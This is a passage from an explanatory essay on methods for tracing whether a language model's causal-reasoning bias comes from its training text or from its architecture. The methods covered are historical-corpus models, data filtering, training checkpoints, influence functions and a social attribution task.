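Other historical models could help check a result. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several, including TypewriterLM (7 billion parameters, with a corpus ending in 1913) and TimeCapsuleLLM (1.2 billion parameters, with a corpus ending in 1875). If a bias appeared in all of them, it would be unlikely to come from a few stray modern documents in one corpus.

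A cleaner experiment would remove the psychology literature from a modern corpus and leave everything else. Tice and colleagues used a list of blocked terms to remove discussion of AI from their pretraining data. The list flagged 9% of the data, which they replaced with more text from the rest of the corpus. A filter for cognitive biases would have to catch business books, news stories and course notes as well as papers, and it would also discard some ordinary text about medicine or money.

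### Following a bias through training

Researchers can also test checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. A bias that comes from the architecture alone could be present before training starts, like the U-shaped influence that Chowdhury measured in untrained networks. A bias learned from text should appear during pretraining, and one that comes from human raters should appear only after pretraining.

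*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* did this for stereotypes, with more than 780 checkpoints. In OLMo 2 1B, most of the stereotyping appeared in the first 7% of pretraining, at about the time the model acquired basic language skills. Timing alone therefore can't separate the influence of the text from that of the training objective, because the model is learning so much else at the same time.

The study also compared the models with their training text. For each pair of sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent, it measured which of the two words appeared with "Italy" more often than chance would predict. The stronger the association in the text, the more the models tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence. This link was absent before training and present from training step 2,000 onward.

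The same method could work for causal explanations. OLMo's corpus is public, so researchers could count how often writers name one cause or several for fires, illnesses, engine faults and bankruptcies, and then measure the model's preference for OR on each topic. The preference should follow the counts if it comes from the text, but not if it comes from the architecture. A match would not show whether the writers were right, because joint causes may really be more common in bankruptcies than in engine faults.

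Checkpoints are less useful for studying biases that depend on difficult reasoning. Early checkpoints in the stereotype study often failed to give any valid answer to multiple-choice questions, even when given five examples. A disjunctive bias might seem to emerge halfway through pretraining only because the model had just become able to follow the task.

### Tracing an answer to training documents

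Influence methods start from a model's answer and estimate which training documents made it more likely. The exact way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, train the model again and see what changes. Influence functions approximate this with a formula:

influence of document x on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

Here f is the quantity to explain, such as how much more probability the model assigns to "no" than to "yes" when asked whether D is a blicket. ∇L(x) describes how the loss on document x changes with the model's weights, and ∇f describes how f changes with them. H describes the curvature of the loss, which determines how far a small push from one document would move the weights.

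Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method on two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million documents by their influence on answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematics questions per model. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger, but almost never for the mathematics questions. The influential documents for mathematics often demonstrated a method, such as a formula for the slope of a line, and each usually contributed little to the answer.

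This difference suggests a test for the disjunctive bias. If models learn it from text about biases, a few papers on blickets should rank among the most influential passages. If they learn it from everyday explanations, many passages about alarms, faults and accidents should each have a small influence. Researchers could then read the highest-ranked passages and check whether the writers' conclusions fit the evidence, which might help distinguish copied errors from accurate reports.

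Ranking all the pretraining data by its influence on the answer to one question takes about as much computation as pretraining itself, so Ruis and colleagues used a sample of 2.5 billion tokens. A sample could easily miss the few papers that matter. If the architecture caused the bias, one would expect the data to have no influence, but that would be hard to tell apart from influence spread thinly across many documents.

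It is also unclear how well the estimates predict the effect of actually changing the data. Ruis and colleagues found that removing influential documents from a fine-tuning set reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the real effects of such changes in language models. Retraining is an imperfect check because its results vary with the randomness of training, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) points out.

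Influence methods may therefore be most useful for choosing which passages to change. Researchers could rewrite the explanations these methods rank highest so that they name joint causes, do the same to an equal number of randomly chosen explanations for comparison, and train several models on each version.

### Testing models on the social task

Another test, which needs no training, is to give models the social task, in which participants decide whether dolls' behavior is due to personality or to the toys. Adolescents accept evidence for the toys more readily than adults do. GX-Chen and colleagues compared models with people only on the blicket task, where adolescents answer much like adults.

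If models copy adults, their answers should resemble adults' answers on both tasks, favoring OR for the machine and personality for the dolls, even when the evidence points to the toys. If a model's answers still favored OR but readily identified the toys as the cause, they would look more like an adolescent's. That would be some evidence against the inheritance hypothesis, since adults write most of the training text.

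The test would need one version without clear evidence and another in which the evidence points to personality. Otherwise, a model that made little use of the evidence on either task could give the same answers as an adult on both. Researchers should also change the story, because a model may have learned from textbooks that people overrate personality, and may correct for this.

Comparing cultures could make the test more informative. If models inherit the personality bias from text, a model trained mainly on text from the East Asian populations where the bias is weaker should show less of it than an otherwise identical model trained on American text. That result would be stronger evidence of a link between the bias and the text than a match with American adults. It would not show whether the two groups of writers explain the same behavior differently or describe people who behave differently.
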